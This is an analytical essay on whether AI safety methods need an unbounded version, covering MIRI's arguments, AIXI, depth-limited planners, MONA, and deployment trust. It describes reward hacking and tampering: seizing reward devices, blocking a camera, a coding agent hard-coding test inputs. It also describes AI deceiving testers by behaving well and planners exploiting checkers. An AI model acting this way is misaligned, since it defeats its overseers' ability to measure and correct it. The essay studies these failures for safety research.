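# Must an AI safety method have an unbounded version? Three readings of the demand

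## What an unbounded analogue is and who asks for one

AI alignment is the field concerned with making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, act as people intend. Some alignment researchers, chiefly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, have asked that researchers first solve a safety problem on paper, assuming unlimited computing power, even though nobody would ever run the resulting program. They argue, with chess as their standard example, that a practical method approximates some ideal procedure, and that the people proposing the method should be able to write that procedure down.

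### Chess from Poe to Deep Blue

Edgar Allan Poe, in *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (April 1836), discussed a touring automaton, dressed as a Turk, that played chess against members of the public. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside it, but he also argued that no pure machine could play chess. Poe thought Charles Babbage's calculating engine was conceivable because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the step before. But "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", he wrote. Even if the machine's own movements were fixed in advance, he argued, its opponent's free choices would disrupt them.

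Poe missed that a machine only needs a rule that returns a move for any position; each move doesn't have to follow from the last. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Claude Shannon, 1950) calls such a rule a strategy and describes one that plays perfectly. It lists every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. Every game ends, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. The strategy marks each finished game as a win, a draw or a loss, and works backward from there.

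The whole procedure fits on a page if the game is small enough. Take Nim with two piles, one holding a single match and the other holding two. The players take turns, each removing as many matches as they like from one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. Only five complete games are possible:

| First player takes | Second player takes | Then | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| the single match | both matches of the pair | – | second player |
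| the single match | one match of the pair | first player takes the last match | first player |
| one match of the pair | the single match | first player takes the last match | first player |
| one match of the pair | the other match of the pair | first player takes the last match | first player |
| both matches of the pair | the single match | – | second player |

A win for the first player scores +1 and a loss scores −1. The second player always picks the reply with the lowest score, so the first player scores −1 by taking the single match (the second player then takes the pair) or by taking both matches of the pair. Taking one match of the pair scores +1 whatever the reply, so the first player chooses that move and wins.

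Chess adds draws, which score 0, and an enormous number of branches. Shannon reckoned on about 30 legal moves in a typical position, hence roughly 10³ possibilities for a move by each side, and 10¹²⁰ variations over a game of 40 moves. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, he wrote. (His own figures actually give something like 10¹⁰⁶.)

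So he turned to a program that someone could run. It looks a few moves ahead, stops, and scores the resulting positions with a rough formula: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for things like mobility and weak pawns. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, in 1997. Getting there took further ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, which finds the same answer with less work by skipping branches that cannot affect the choice of move. In the Nim game, suppose the program has already calculated that taking one match of the pair is worth +1. It then checks taking the single match, finds that the second player has a winning reply, and drops that branch without examining the other reply.

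Nim, unlike chess, also has a simple rule that shows who can win from any position without a search. A player can write the size of each pile in binary, one above the other, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can force a win. Here the piles are 01 and 10, with a single one in each column, so the first player can win, as the search found. Shannon noted that by 1950 someone had already built a machine that used this rule to play Nim perfectly.

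### The terms

Shannon's full search is an *unbounded solution* to chess, meaning a fully specified program that would solve the problem if run on a computer with unlimited power. A program is fully specified if it has an *effective specification*, a description complete enough for a programmer to turn into code, with no quantity left undefined. "Play the best move" is not an effective specification because it leaves out how to compute which move is best.

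A *bounded solution* is a program that solves the problem on a computer that people could build. Examples are a program that plays Nim by the binary rule and Deep Blue, if "solving" chess means beating the world champion rather than playing perfectly.

The *unbounded analogue* of a method is the unbounded solution that its designers mean it to approximate. The full search is the unbounded analogue of Shannon's practical chess program, because the program would become the full search if it looked ahead to the end of every game and used the actual result instead of a rough score. Asking for the unbounded analogue of a safety method means asking what corresponds to the full search for that method.

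### AIXI

Chess came with its rules and its goal already defined, and most of what people want from AI does not. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, made the point with two examples. Given unlimited computing power, optimal chess becomes trivial, but driving a car does not, because stating exactly what the problem is would already be a challenge. His own proposal for the general case is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that acts in unknown surroundings and tries to collect as much numerical reward as it can. On each turn the agent does the following:

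1. It considers every computer program that might be its environment, meaning every program that reads the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
2. It throws out the programs that contradict what has happened so far.
3. It weights each remaining program by its simplicity. A program *l* bits long gets weight 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves the weight.
4. For every possible plan, it works out the total reward that each remaining program would pay, multiplies by that program's weight, and adds up the results.
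5. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest sum, receives a new observation and reward, and begins again.

The value of a plan *p* is the sum over all remaining programs *q* of 2⁻ˡ × V(*p*, *q*), where *l* is the length of *q* and V(*p*, *q*) is the reward *p* would collect if *q* were the true environment. Suppose only two programs remain, of 3 bits and 5 bits, with weights 1/8 and 1/32. A cautious plan earns a reward of 2 under the short program and nothing under the long one, so its value is 0.25. A second plan earns 1 under the short program and 10 under the long one, so its value is 0.125 + 0.3125 = 0.4375. AIXI picks the second plan, although most of that plan's value comes from the less likely program.

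The weighting and discarding come from Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's earlier theory of ideal prediction. Hutter put that theory inside an agent that also chooses actions.

AIXI is therefore an unbounded solution to reward maximisation but not to safety, and its exact definition makes it easy to explain why. If the agent can reach the device that issues its rewards, the plan with the highest predicted reward very likely involves seizing the device and rigging the rewards.

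Hutter also defined a cut-down version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length *l* and lets each run for time *t*. A computer could in principle run this "time-bounded" version, but it is far from a bounded solution because its running time grows as *t*·2ˡ. For programs of 1,000 bits, about a line or two of text, 2ˡ is around 10³⁰¹.

### What "unlimited" covers

Unlimited computing power is one of several idealisations, and people who call a piece of theory unrealistic are often objecting to a different one. A theorist may assume that the agent knows its environment perfectly or is large enough to simulate all of it. A theorist may also assume that the world stands still while the agent computes its next action, or that the agent is separate from the world and interacts with it only by receiving observations and taking actions.

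A chess program meets all of these assumptions. It has the complete rules, the board is small, the position doesn't change while it computes, and no legal move can affect the computer it runs on. AIXI has to learn what its environment is, so it gives up perfect knowledge, but it still takes turns with the environment and is separate from it. Hutter gives the agent and the environment separate working memories, and neither can access the other's. The model therefore doesn't cover a robot that can drop something heavy on its own processor. These further assumptions make a model *unrealistic*, whereas *unbounded* refers only to computing power. A result can be either one without the other, and a faster computer doesn't make an unrealistic model realistic.

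"Unlimited computing power" is ambiguous. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Unphysically large finite computer* describes an ordinary computer that is too big for the universe, which he roughly estimates might allow 10¹⁰⁰ computations in total. Searching all 10¹²⁰ variations of chess would need such a computer. His *Hypercomputer* describes an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary computer could settle, however large. His example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any given program, whether it will ever stop.

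A solution that needs a hypercomputer might be irrelevant to any real program. To address this, one proposal from a 2015 online exchange about MIRI's research requires an unbounded algorithm to be a limit of bounded ones, meaning that ordinary programs come arbitrarily close to it as they are given more computing power. Maximising an arbitrary function would qualify, as would finding a proof of a statement when one exists.

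In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) make the requirement exact. They hold that any ideal of a perfect agent must be *limit computable*, since otherwise it could not guide practical research. A quantity is limit computable if some ordinary program produces a series of guesses that converges on it. A user can stop the program at any moment and take the latest guess, but won't know how good it is. Leike and Hutter then prove that the standard form of AIXI, which plans for an infinite future, is not limit computable.

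Two obstacles keep the best-known unbounded agent from being limit computable. Two actions may have exactly the same value, and although either would do, it is hard to establish that they are tied. The usual definition of value also conditions on the agent surviving forever. Leike and Hutter avoid the first obstacle by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best, and the second by defining value recursively. The resulting agent is limit computable. The exact agent therefore fails the proposed test but a near-optimal relative passes, which suggests asking for nearly ideal analogues rather than perfect ones.

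Passing is a weaker assurance than it sounds, though, because a limit of bounded algorithms may come with no indication of how much computing power is enough. The halting problem is an example. A program can guess that another program never stops, run that program, and change its guess if that program stops. The guesses always settle on the truth, so the halting problem is limit computable, even though it is Yudkowsky's own example of a job for a hypercomputer. But as long as the guess remains "never stops", nobody can tell whether it is final.

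### Who makes the demand

MIRI's stated mission is to ensure that the arrival of smarter-than-human AI goes well. According to its *Final fundraiser day* (2015), MIRI's core research team began the summer of 2015 with three people, including co-founder Yudkowsky, and gained a fourth in August. The group specialised in mathematical research on idealised reasoning and decision-making, now usually called agent foundations. Yudkowsky calls the method unbounded analysis.

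Nate Soares set out MIRI's case in the 2015 essay *MIRI's Approach*. He divided the open problems of AI into two kinds: those that people could already solve in principle but not yet in practice, and those that nobody could solve even by brute force. Computer vision was of the first kind, because a cut-down AIXI would learn to answer well if it were given an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. But nobody could program a machine to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, even with a computer the size of Jupiter. MIRI chose to work on problems of this second kind.

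Soares did not expect anyone to run the brute-force programs, and pointed out that Deep Blue never computed a full game tree. When a commenter objected that AI is a field of approximations, he replied that he would readily accept a solution that relied heavily on statistical modelling, as long as it explained how to do the task in principle.

The essay is based on the inference that someone who cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power cannot solve it with less. Soares draws three different conclusions from it about what researchers should do, and moves between them without saying that he is doing so.

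On the *deployment reading*, we need an unbounded solution before we can trust a powerful system enough to deploy it. MIRI wants the tools to analyse smarter-than-human systems "before we deploy them". On the *clarity reading*, a researcher who cannot state an unbounded solution does not yet understand the problem and is probably "missing some important conceptual tools". On the *selection reading*, the demand is a way of choosing what to work on, and good problems are those that would stay unsolved "even if the challenge were far simpler".

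## Does failing with unlimited computing power imply failing with less?

All three readings of the demand rest on one inference: if nobody can solve a problem with unlimited computing power, nobody can solve it with less. As a statement about computers this is true, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Every program that fits a small computer also runs on a larger one.
2. So a program that solves a problem on a small computer also solves it on an unlimited one, and if no program works on the unlimited computer, none works on the small one.

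Anyone who moved Deep Blue's program to an unlimited computer would have an unbounded solution to the problem of beating Kasparov. Nearly all of the computer's power would go unused, but the definition of an unbounded solution doesn't require a program to use the power it has.

The proof needs two conditions. First, the program must behave the same way on both computers. A chess program told to search for three minutes will look further ahead on a faster machine and may choose different moves, so the larger computer has to count steps and stop where the smaller one would have stopped. Second, the problem must stay the same. Deep Blue would face a harder problem if Kasparov also got an unlimited computer.

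### Four claims that sound alike

A proof this short can't support very much, and people who appeal to it may have any of four claims in mind:

- The *existence claim*: if a bounded solution exists, so does an unbounded one.
- The *knowledge claim*: whoever knows a bounded solution knows an unbounded one.
- The *priority claim*: researchers must find the unbounded solution first, as something separate from the bounded solution and simpler.
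- The *limit claim*: a given algorithm stays safe as its computing power grows without limit.

The proof establishes both the existence claim and the knowledge claim, but nobody learns much from the second, because the unbounded solution is just the bounded one. For example, someone asked for an unbounded solution to Nim can fully meet the request by giving the binary rule, without thinking about searching through games. On this reading, only people who already know they have no working method can fail to meet the demand.

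The knowledge claim depends on what "knows" means, because people can have a working program without knowing that it works. Suppose a team has a hundred Nim programs, one of which plays perfectly. The team has a bounded solution but can't say which program it is. With unlimited computing power, the team could find it by testing each program against every possible series of replies. It could even do without the original hundred by generating every program up to some length, running each for a limited number of steps, and keeping the first one that passed the test.

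So if a bounded solution exists, anyone who can write the test for success as a program also has an unbounded one. This gives the inference some content, because people who can't find an unbounded solution to a solvable problem must be unable to write the test. With Soares's diamond machine, for example, nobody knew how to write the part that counts the diamond in a predicted future.

More often, we know that something works in the laboratory but not why. Soares, writing for MIRI, gives the example of a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm (trial and error with random variation and selection) to design an oscillator on a circuit board. One of the resulting circuits didn't use the board's capacitors. Instead, its tracks acted as a radio antenna, and it amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The circuit passed its test but would have failed without a computer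 nearby. More computing power wouldn't have exposed the problem, because a simulation of the board would have left out radio reception unless someone had thought to include it.

The priority claim doesn't follow from the proof. The proof allows the bounded and unbounded solutions to be the same program, so it gives no reason to expect a separate, simpler unbounded solution, let alone one that comes first. Soares's wording is more careful than the slogan. He wrote that a programmer who can't say how to do a task with a Jupiter-sized computer "probably" isn't ready to write a practical version, and he granted that neural network researchers could have got quite far with no formal understanding of probability.

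Soares argues from history that theory should come first, but the history is mixed. In chess, the unbounded solution came decades before the practical one. When Jacob Cannell pressed him in a comment, however, Soares turned to the expert systems of the 1970s, which drew conclusions from hand-built databases using ad hoc rules. Judea Pearl and others later developed a proper theory of probabilistic reasoning, which replaced a whole class of those rules. This is a good example of theory improving practice, but the practice came first. Cannell also thought Soares had overstated the improvement. He recalled that the new theory had quickly displaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally replaced most of the rest.

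### A planner that is safe up to depth 4

The limit claim doesn't follow either, as a small example shows. Suppose a planner considers every plan up to a certain number of steps, its search depth, and carries out the one with the highest reward. Doing the intended job takes two steps and scores 10, while tampering with the device that records the score takes five steps and scores 1,000.

| Search depth | Best plan the planner finds | Score |
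|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | the intended plan | 10 |
| 5 or more | the tampering plan | 1,000 |

The planner does its job when it searches four steps ahead, but it tampers when it has unlimited computing power. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10,000 four-step plans and 100,000 five-step plans. If the programmers limit the search by time instead of by depth, a computer ten times as fast can search five steps ahead, which is enough to make a safe planner unsafe.

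This doesn't contradict the proof, because an unlimited computer can run the planner with the depth still set to 4, and that program is safe. The unsafe program is the one with the limit removed. Which of them counts as "the same method with more computing power" depends on whether the depth limit is part of the design or was added only because hardware is slow.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studies a closely related planner. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible over a whole task. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, counts only the reward for the next step and adds an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. The foresight comes from the overseer, and training no longer favours a long scheme that the overseer wouldn't have approved.

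One of their experiments takes place on a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera pointed at the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want one box in the hole, and the task ends when the camera sees one go in. But an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes into the hole. Tampering with the camera this way earns about 2 instead of 1. The step penalty can't cancel that gain, because that would take 100 extra steps and the task lasts at most 50.

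Farquhar and colleagues varied the agent's horizon, the number of steps over which it maximises reward, from 1 to 50. With accurate approval from the overseer, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the task, and tampering became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, the results fell into the same three bands as in the table. Agents with short horizons tended to fail, those with medium horizons did what the designers wanted, and those with long horizons tampered. In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could safely be.

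Limiting planning depth is an imperfect way to control safety, though, even in theory. Farquhar and colleagues describe a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps ends badly. They also note that an agent with a short horizon can reach a long hack by accident. Suppose the depth-4 planner replans after each step. If some harmless four-step plan is worth 12 and happens to start with the same step as the tampering plan, the planner will take that step. Tampering is then four steps away, and the planner finds it. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than a deliberate search, which is plausible, but a depth limit still doesn't by itself prove an agent safe.

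Planning further ahead can make an agent perform worse even when its reward is correct. *POMRL* (2022) builds on a 2015 analysis of agents that estimate a model of the world from data and then use it to plan. These agents multiply each reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, which gives them an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 steps if γ is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. A longer horizon accounts for more future rewards but also makes the plan more sensitive to the model's errors. In simulations with between 5 and 50 samples per task, the best horizon was longer when the agent had more samples. An agent with a poor model needs more data, because a faster computer would only let it plan further ahead with the same errors.

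### Does the limit condemn the planner?

*Omnipotence test for AI safety*, by Yudkowsky, makes the strongest case for condemning a method that fails with unlimited computing power. He asks programmers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If the result would be a catastrophe, they should treat that as a bug, however unlikely the scenario. He argues that if NASA discovered that an alignment of four planets would crash its code and blow up a rocket, it would fix the code, even if no such alignment were due for a century. By the same standard, he considers a program faulty if it searches for a way around a security measure, even if its programmers are confident that it will find nothing, since they could have used the computing power for something else.

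A planner with its depth fixed at 4 can still fail this test. The fixed depth protects against faster hardware, but Yudkowsky's scenario also gives the agent new options. If tampering takes only one step, the depth-4 planner tampers. Yudkowsky would prefer a design that detects when it has gained an ability nobody has vetted and pauses until a programmer approves. He would still use estimates of what an agent can't do, but only as a second line of defence.

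Yudkowsky is right that the fault is in the reward, and that a depth limit doesn't fix it. That doesn't mean nobody should run the planner. A crane would collapse under an unlimited load, so engineers work out how much it can carry and keep loads well below that.

Unlike a crane, the planner gives no warning as it nears its limit. It behaves identically and faultlessly at depths 2, 3 and 4, so tests at those depths would give no reason to expect trouble at depth 5. The best reason to think about the limit, even when nobody intends to go near it, is that the full search immediately exposes a flaw in the reward that these tests miss.

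Scott Garrabrant's essay *Robustness to scale* takes a position between condemning such systems and accepting them. Garrabrant uses the term "robustness to scaling up" for the property in the limit claim, and suggests checking for it by asking what would happen if the AI actually maximised whatever it is optimising. Proposals that fail this check worry him a great deal, because he expects capabilities to grow a lot, perhaps quickly. But he accepts that people may have to depend on systems that fail it and "be careful not to push them too far".

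To do that, they need to know roughly how deep a search is too deep. Farquhar and colleagues concede that designers won't know in practice how complicated the reward hack is (the behaviour that earns reward in a way they didn't want), and will have to guess conservatively. *SimHack* (2026) tries to improve on guessing, although it deals with the length of training, not the depth of search. It draws on 325 training runs with two small language models and two known loopholes, which took about 9,000 hours of GPU time. For a training recipe outside that set, it predicts when reward hacking will typically take hold, and also gives a more cautious estimate, the 20th percentile. Even if that prediction were perfect, hacking would already have taken hold in one run out of five by the cautious estimate. That risk is acceptable when deciding when to start checking a coding model, but much too high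 for a system that could do irreversible damage the first time it tampered.

Real systems may not have a clean threshold anyway. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined the features. For a database, the visible tests might check selecting, joining and grouping separately, and a hidden test would need all three in one query. They measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. Letting the agents search for longer didn't reliably close the gap and often made the worst cases worse. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs.

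Yet models that did better on a test of general knowledge and reasoning had smaller gaps. People loosely call both more search and a more capable model "more power", but here the gap grew with the first and shrank with the second. The gap doesn't measure only cheating, since an agent that tries honestly and fails to make the features work together will also show one, and some of the weaker models' larger gaps may be plain incompetence. Either way, these results don't show safety steadily falling or steadily rising with power.

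### Can extra computing power make a problem harder?

In the comments on MIRI's 2015 essay, Cannell suggested that anyone with a huge amount of computing power will naturally try to predict the world far into the future. The number of possible futures grows exponentially, and it becomes almost impossible to define which are good. He thought it might be easier to start with a small model of the world and a simple set of values and extend both together, as children do.

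Soares replied that anyone with too much computing power "can always just... not use it". He argued that, at worst, the extra power makes the problem no easier. This is the two-line proof stated informally, and it is correct for a single program working on a fixed problem. The owner of the depth-4 planner can buy a faster computer and leave the depth at 4.

Cannell then explained that he had meant the difficulty of finding the right algorithm. His example was simulating an infinite universe. The practical answer is a program that computes only what someone is looking at, as some video games do, so the size of the universe doesn't matter. A researcher who starts by imagining unlimited computing power has no reason to think of this. Soares had been defending the existence claim and Cannell was attacking the priority claim, so both could be right. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, sided with Cannell,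 arguing that assuming unlimited power could lead researchers to look in the wrong places, which is an objection to a way of choosing problems and not to the proof.

Eli Sennesh argued that if a theory gives two agents unlimited resources, they can't reason about each other. Soares's reply doesn't resolve this difficulty. Suppose Ann and Bob each write a program that shows one side of a coin. Ann wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. Each program simulates the other to predict which side it will show. Ann's program then shows the side it predicted, and Bob's shows the opposite side. The predictions can't both be correct, because the coins would then have to both match and differ. Neither simulation ever finishes, because each contains the other.

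With limited resources the puzzle has a dull answer. A program with a million steps to spend can simulate one that stops after a thousand, and the smaller program has to guess. Unlimited power for both sides removes the difference in size that made prediction possible. Ann can't escape by leaving her own power unused, either. If she limits her program to a thousand steps and Bob doesn't limit his, Bob's program predicts hers perfectly and wins every time. (Both players could choose at random, but then neither can predict the other's actual move.)

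So Soares's reply fails when the extra power also goes to someone else. Encryption is an example. A good cipher with a 128-bit key keeps a message secret because no eavesdropper can try all 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) keys. If everyone had unlimited computing power, the eavesdropper would try them all, and only a key as long as the message would be safe. Sending long secret messages with a short key therefore has a bounded solution, but no unbounded one if the eavesdropper is unbounded too. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the stronger eavesdropper changes the problem, so the proof's second condition isn't met.

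The same thing can happen inside a single AI system. *Robustness to scale* describes a system in which one part, the planner, suggests plans and another, the checker, looks for faults in them. If the planner becomes much stronger than the checker, it may produce plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. Leaving computing power unused therefore helps only if the designers hold back the right part.

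The environment can also change. In the same discussion, a commenter called Manfred pointed out that an agent gets more options as it gets smarter. A simple stamp-collecting AI can only buy stamps, but one as intelligent as a person could get a job to pay for them, steal the money, or buy a printing press. For the depth-4 planner, a single new action might cut the tampering plan from five steps to three. The planner would then tamper, even though its computer and search depth had not changed.

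Restraint is also a disadvantage when there are competitors. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with their method will, almost by definition, collect less reward than one trained in the ordinary way. A company whose planner scores 10 may struggle to keep the depth at 4 when a rival reports a score of 1,000, especially if nobody has yet noticed how the rival's planner gets that score.

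Cannell proposed testing for safety early, on something like a hundred childlike AIs, and continuing to build on the safest designs. Sennesh answered that this would require safety guarantees that still hold when the system gets more resources. He wanted theorems about how safe a design is with a given amount of computing power. For example, a design might become less certain about its goals as its resources grew, and so act more cautiously until people had trained it further, with a proven bound on how fast the caution sets in. A much more limited theorem would be enough for the planner, namely that if it commits to a whole plan at the start, it is safe at any depth smaller than the number of steps in the shortest tampering plan. Researchers have proved claims about the limit for some algorithms, but a theorem of the kind Sennesh wanted would also cover the depths at which someone might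 actually run the program.

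## The demand as a condition for trusting a deployed system

A theorem like the one Sennesh wanted would tell a company how much power it could safely give a system before releasing it. No company has one, so its trust has to rest on something else. On the deployment reading, nothing else is good enough for a powerful system until someone has found an unbounded solution. The argument has three premises:

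1. The *testing premise*: tests cannot establish that a system is safe if it searches through options that the tests didn't cover.
2. The *explanation premise*: confidence in such a system therefore requires an account of why it will produce only acceptable results.
3. The *unbounded premise*: nobody can have such an account without an unbounded solution.

If all three are true, nobody can justifiably trust such a system without an unbounded solution. The conclusion doesn't cover every program. The Nim game described earlier can be played in only five ways, so a tester can try them all, and a program that passes needs no further explanation.

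Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, come closest to stating the whole argument. They consider even extensive testing insufficient if only a "gut-level intuition" suggests that the system will keep working elsewhere. They also want a formal understanding of exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and exactly why this practical system should solve it. Explaining why it should work has to wait until someone builds a practical system, but they think researchers can start describing the problem now. For chess, the description would include a definition of checkmate, game trees, and the method of working backward from finished games. Without those ideas, they write, it would be "quite difficult to justify confidence in a chess heuristic".

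### What tests can establish

If a system's failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

The calculation assumes that real use resembles the tests, which would not have been true of Bird and Layzell's evolved circuit. That circuit was supposed to generate an oscillating signal but instead picked one up by radio from a nearby computer. If it passed 3,000 tests on the laboratory bench, the calculation would give a failure rate below 0.1%. But if a fifth of the customers had no computer nearby, the circuit would fail for 20% of the customers. Another million tests on the same bench would lower the calculated rate, but the circuit would still fail for those customers.

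Anyone who thought to switch off the computer could have exposed this fault. The genetic algorithm that designed the circuit is harder to test, and it is the subject of Soares's argument in his 2015 essay for MIRI. On a simulated board without radio signals, the algorithm would have designed ordinary oscillators and the engineers would have approved it, but on a real board it could still have produced the antenna. Soares expects this problem to be much larger when the search is smarter than the people testing it. Soares and Fallenstein add that such a system might carry out plans that its programmers had never encountered and could not imagine.

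Cannell, who had proposed testing for safety early, wanted developers to show by experiment that their systems stay benevolent as they gradually increase the systems' number, speed and knowledge. He wrote that this is the best anyone can do in a field where everything is an approximation and formal analysis fails. Small steps help because each new system is more like the last one tested than it would be after a single jump. But developers get a warning only if trouble also arrives gradually, and the planner that was faultless at depth 4 tampered at depth 5 without warning.

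Some failures may also be impossible to observe early. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that a system must be quite capable before it can deceive its programmers by behaving well. Developers who test less capable systems might therefore never see the problem, and they can't safely wait to correct a lethal failure after it happens. He allowed that they could try to provoke such problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to guess correctly which ones were coming.

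The testing premise still holds. Tests can reveal faults and measure how often known ones occur, but passing them doesn't show what a search will do with options the tests didn't include.

### Does trust require an explanation?

People trust judges, surgeons and pilots without being able to explain how a brain produces only acceptable decisions. Even Soares, answering reviewers' doubts about a MIRI paper in 2016, accepted that humans more or less trust themselves most of the time. Cannell asked whether anyone could guarantee the safety of future human populations. People have children even though nobody can give that guarantee.

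Trust in people has support that trust in a new kind of machine would lack. People have a very long record of how humans behave, and a new surgeon is built like all the earlier ones. Soares and Fallenstein point out that artificial agents don't share humans' evolutionary history. Societies also limit the damage any one person can do, through second opinions, courts of appeal and co-pilots. The human example therefore supports limited trust in something familiar, and gives much less reason to trust an unfamiliar system with a great deal of power.

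Methods in engineering and medicine have often worked before anyone could explain them. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Cannell's example was computer graphics, where programmers judge a new technique by trying it rather than by proving it better than the old one. Soares and Fallenstein grant that practice has often come before theory, and limit their claim to applications where mistakes can kill people.

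That limit makes sense, because how much confidence people need depends on what they could lose. Say a success brings a benefit *B* and a failure causes a loss *L*. Deploying the system is worthwhile on average if (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, so the failure rate *p* must be below *B*/(*B* + *L*). When the loss is much larger than the benefit, this is roughly *B*/*L*. The earlier formula then gives the number of clean tests needed:

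| Loss from a failure, compared with the benefit of a success | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as large | about 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 10,000 times as large | about 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 million times as large | about 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |
| 1 billion times as large | about 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion |

A company could run three million automated tests, but it would be harder to make sure they cover every condition that matters in real use. Suppose there is a 1% chance that real use includes a condition the tests left out and that the system fails as a result. No number of passed tests reduces that 1%, so testing alone can't reach the last three rows of the table. The company would need some other reason to think that the untested conditions don't matter.

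An explanation can provide that reason. Someone who knows that the evolved circuit works as a radio knows that its behaviour depends on the distance to the nearest computer and not on the colour of the bench. That knowledge is useful, though it falls far short of proving that the circuit will always behave acceptably. The explanation premise is therefore too strong. When the possible loss is very large, developers do need more than tests, but each partial explanation can justify a little more trust. Soares's 2015 wording fits this weaker version, since he asked for an "unusually high level of confidence" before anyone begins testing a superintelligent agent online, and confidence is a matter of degree.

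### A strict condition or a forecast?

Soares stated the demand more strongly in some places than in others. In the essay for MIRI, he wrote that "extensive testing is essential, but not sufficient", but he merely called it "important" to understand how the search process works and why it should find only satisfactory solutions.

A year later, Soares came closer to a strict condition. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, had asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three MIRI papers. In his reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), he wrote that a solid understanding of how an AI system does its abstract reasoning is "fairly indispensable" for anyone who wants sufficient guarantees that smarter-than-human AI will be safe and robust.

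"Fairly" already softens "indispensable", and elsewhere in the same reply Soares treats the question as one of difficulty. One of the grant-maker's technical advisers had written that people were unlikely to develop such a principled understanding of practical AI systems. Soares didn't think anyone disagreed about that default outcome. He guessed that the dispute was over how hard it would be to align smarter-than-human systems without that understanding, and said he was probably much more pessimistic. He also thought basic research could change what kind of powerful AI comes first more easily than the advisers believed.

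The difference affects what would count as evidence against him. A strict condition is about what people are entitled to believe before they deploy a system, so one harmless deployment doesn't refute it, just as getting home safely doesn't show that a drunk driver was justified in expecting to. A forecast that alignment will be very hard without principled understanding is easier to test, because a long run of successes with increasingly capable systems would count heavily against it.

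There is some evidence of that kind, but only for existing systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for staff at the AI company Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. These opinions are compatible if most of the difficulty begins once AI systems are smarter than the people checking them, and Soares's forecast was about such systems.

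Soares's statements, strict or not, are about understanding. Neither "not sufficient" nor "fairly indispensable" refers to a program for an unlimited computer, so the deployment reading still needs the unbounded premise to connect understanding to such a program.

### Does an explanation require an unbounded solution?

The unbounded premise is trivially true if a safe program counts as its own unbounded solution, but having the program doesn't explain why it is safe. The premise is more than trivial only if "unbounded solution" means a separate ideal procedure that the practical system approximates. It then becomes the much stronger claim that no other kind of explanation of the system's safety is adequate.

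Bird and Layzell's circuit is a small counterexample to the premise. People know about the antenna because somebody examined the circuit and traced its signal to its source. That explanation predicts where the circuit will work and where it will fail, and nobody needed an ideal version of the genetic algorithm to find it. A supporter of the premise could reply that the circuit was small enough to examine, and that the explanation doesn't cover the next circuit the algorithm designs. Both points are fair, but they show only that this kind of explanation is limited, while the premise is that there is none.

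The planner from the previous section is a better counterexample. It looks four steps ahead, and tampering takes five. If it commits to a whole plan at the start, anyone who knows these two facts can explain why it won't tamper. Yet the planner's unbounded analogue, the same search with no depth limit, does tamper. So people can have a complete explanation of why a practical system is safe even when the ideal it approximates is dangerous. The explanation's weakness is that it depends on knowing the length of the shortest tampering plan, which may get shorter when the planner's surroundings change.

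An explanation could also concern how developers trained the system. MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues studied, doesn't favour long schemes that the overseer would have rejected. This is a reason to expect better behaviour even from an agent whose reasoning nobody can follow. The explanation is incomplete, because the agent could still acquire bad behaviour in some other way, or the overseer could approve the wrong things.

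Observed behaviour can also justify some confidence. Someone who has never heard of a game tree can reasonably back a chess program that has won 95 of its last 100 games against strong players. Soares and Fallenstein said only that justifying confidence in a chess heuristic without trees would be "quite difficult", but it isn't difficult when the question is whether to back the program. Chess is an easy case, though, because the next opponent will probably play much like the last hundred, and a mistake can only lose a game. A record of good behaviour justifies much less confidence if the system can tell when people are testing it, or if its next job gives it options it has never had.

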